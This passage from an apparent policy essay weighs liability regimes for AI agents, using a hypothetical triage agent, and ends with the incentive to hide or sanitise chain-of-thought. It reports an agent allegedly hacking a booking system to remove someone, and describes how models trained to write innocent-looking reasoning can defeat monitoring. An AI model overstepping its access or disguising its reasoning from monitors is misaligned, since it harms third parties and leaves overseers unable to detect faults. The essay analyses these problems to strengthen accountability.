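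Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, had prepared optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Meanwhile, Munich Re and some underwriters at Lloyd's of London were selling cover for AI systems that perform badly. If most insurers excluded AI losses, a government that made insurance compulsory might have to guarantee some of the cover itself.

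The levels could also give the wrong result in the hospital. A nurse confirms every ranking, so the agent is formally at a low level and the hospital stays liable. Interface would look at how much control users can realistically exercise, and this nurse had very little.

### Protecting companies that pass an audit

In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that private bodies authorised by government should certify AI developers that opted in. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This would give developers a strong reason to open their systems and records to an auditor before anyone was hurt, and they would know in advance what was expected of them.

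Much depends on how strong the protection is. If the triage company had complete immunity after an audit that never tested for the note, the patient would recover nothing from the company, however careless it had been. If the audit only created a rebuttable presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, the patient could still use the reruns to challenge that presumption.

An audit is also a weak basis for immunity as long as no standard sets a pass mark for faithful reasoning and the audited company can choose and pay its auditor. Legal exemptions also face broader suspicion. Zephyr Teachout, writing in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), complains that AI companies have asked for their own regulator, immunity from laws against collusion and freedom from state laws. Critics could easily see audit-based immunity as another such request, though it is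 not Teachout's target.

Supporters could answer much of this criticism by narrowing the protection. It could cover only the risks that the auditor tested, end when the company significantly changes the product, and lapse if the company withheld records. The triage company would then gain some protection against claims about "attends often" if its agent had passed a test on that note, but none against claims about "no fixed address".

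### Legal duties or personality for AI systems

O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose giving AI agents legal duties of their own. These agents, which they call "Law-Following AIs", would be loyal to the person or company they work for but would refuse to break the law for them. O'Keefe et al. argue that AI systems can now reason about laws in ordinary language. They therefore consider it outdated to assume, as earlier scholars mostly did, that programmers would have to translate laws into code, which is unworkable for a word like "reasonable".

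This proposal suits deliberate misconduct best. Axios reports that an Australian user asked an agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. A law-following agent should have stopped before hacking the system. The triage agent broke no obvious law by giving weight to a note, so a general instruction to obey the law would probably not have helped the patient. A more specific duty, such as ranking only on clinical grounds, might have given a court a standard for judging the agent.

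Critics could object that this treats software like a person. Defenders can answer that companies also have legal duties without having minds, and that the duty would work through how developers design the agent. Even sympathetic scholars are cautious. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call the technology "plausibly desirable".

Legal personality would go further by allowing an AI system to own assets and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but no such law followed. One problem is identifying the defendant. *How to Count AIs* points out that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often several instances running on different models.

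A bigger problem is that the agent may be unable to pay damages. A product company could give its triage agent £10,000, declare it a separate legal person and leave the patient to sue it for £1 million. A legislature could require the agent to carry enough insurance, but it could protect the patient just as well by requiring the company to carry that insurance, without making the agent a legal person.

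### Comparing the six

| Proposal | Who has a reason to prevent harm | Who can pay | Effect on readable records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Often the hospital, which controls staffing but not the model | A public hospital; perhaps not a small product company | Mixed, because both full and missing records can hurt a defendant |
| Legal risk for unmonitorable systems | The developer, which chooses the design | Usually a large developer | Rewards keeping them, but may also reward tidying them |
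| Division by control | Whoever controlled the step that went wrong | Depends on who that was | Rewards action logs |
| Strict liability with insurance | The developer | The insurer | Weak by itself, though insurers may demand records |
| Protection after an audit | The developer, until it passes | Possibly nobody, leaving the loss with the patient | Rewards whatever auditors ask to see |
| Duties or personality for AI | The developer, if breaches have consequences for it | Only what the agent owns or insures | None by itself |

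Strict liability with insurance is the best way to get the patient compensated, while dividing liability by control is the best way to find the party that could have prevented the injury. The two can be combined if the insurer pays the patient and then uses Yao's test to decide whom to pursue. Neither proposal settles what should happen to the chain of thought.

### The temptation to hide reasoning

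Korbak and colleagues point out that when developers don't grade a model's chain of thought during training, it may contain things that training discourages in the output, such as an intent to misbehave. That makes the chain of thought useful to a court and potentially expensive for the developer. A company worried about liability could delete the text, train the model to write more innocent-sounding text, or build a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

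Companies already have other reasons to show less of their models' reasoning. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) described showing users only a "sanitized" summary as a fundamental decision about whether outside auditors can interpret a system. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) pointed to a news report that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. Fear of lawsuits need not explain either choice, but it would also encourage companies to show less.

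The incentive to delete depends on what a court does when the text is missing. Suppose a patient with a £1 million claim has a 40 per cent chance of winning if the company keeps its raw reasoning, and 10 per cent if it doesn't:

- expected cost of keeping the text = 0.40 × £1 million = £400,000
- expected cost of having no text = 0.10 × £1 million = £100,000

The company would save £300,000 by not keeping the text. If the court instead presumed a defect when the text was missing, and this raised the patient's chance of winning to 70 per cent, not having the text would cost the company £700,000, and keeping it would save £300,000.

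The presumption works if the company has to decide whether to keep the text before knowing what it contains. A company that reads the text after an injury may find that it gives the patient a 90 per cent chance of winning. Deleting it would then save the company £200,000, despite the presumption. The law should therefore require companies to preserve records automatically from the start, and set heavier penalties for deleting them after an injury.

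LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't say what evidence to keep. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios, but their request can't recover the agents' messages that OpenAI had already erased on 6 July.

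According to Just Security, prosecutors can sometimes prove a defendant's mental state through wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding facts that would make the conduct unlawful. A company that turned off logging so that its managers would never learn of a fault might be at risk, but it would be much harder to accuse a company that chose a less readable model because it was faster.

Tidying is the more difficult problem, because a company can keep every word of a model's reasoning and still have trained the model to write reasoning that looks harmless. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Punishing companies for suspicious sentences would encourage them to train models this way. Courts and regulators could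 reduce that incentive by treating such sentences as a reason for further tests rather than proof of fault, and by rewarding good results on independent monitorability tests, whatever the reasoning contains.

A legislature could also reduce fines for a developer that finds worrying reasoning, reports it promptly and fixes the cause. The reduction should apply only to fines, because reducing compensation too would leave the injured patient with less money as a result of the developer's report.
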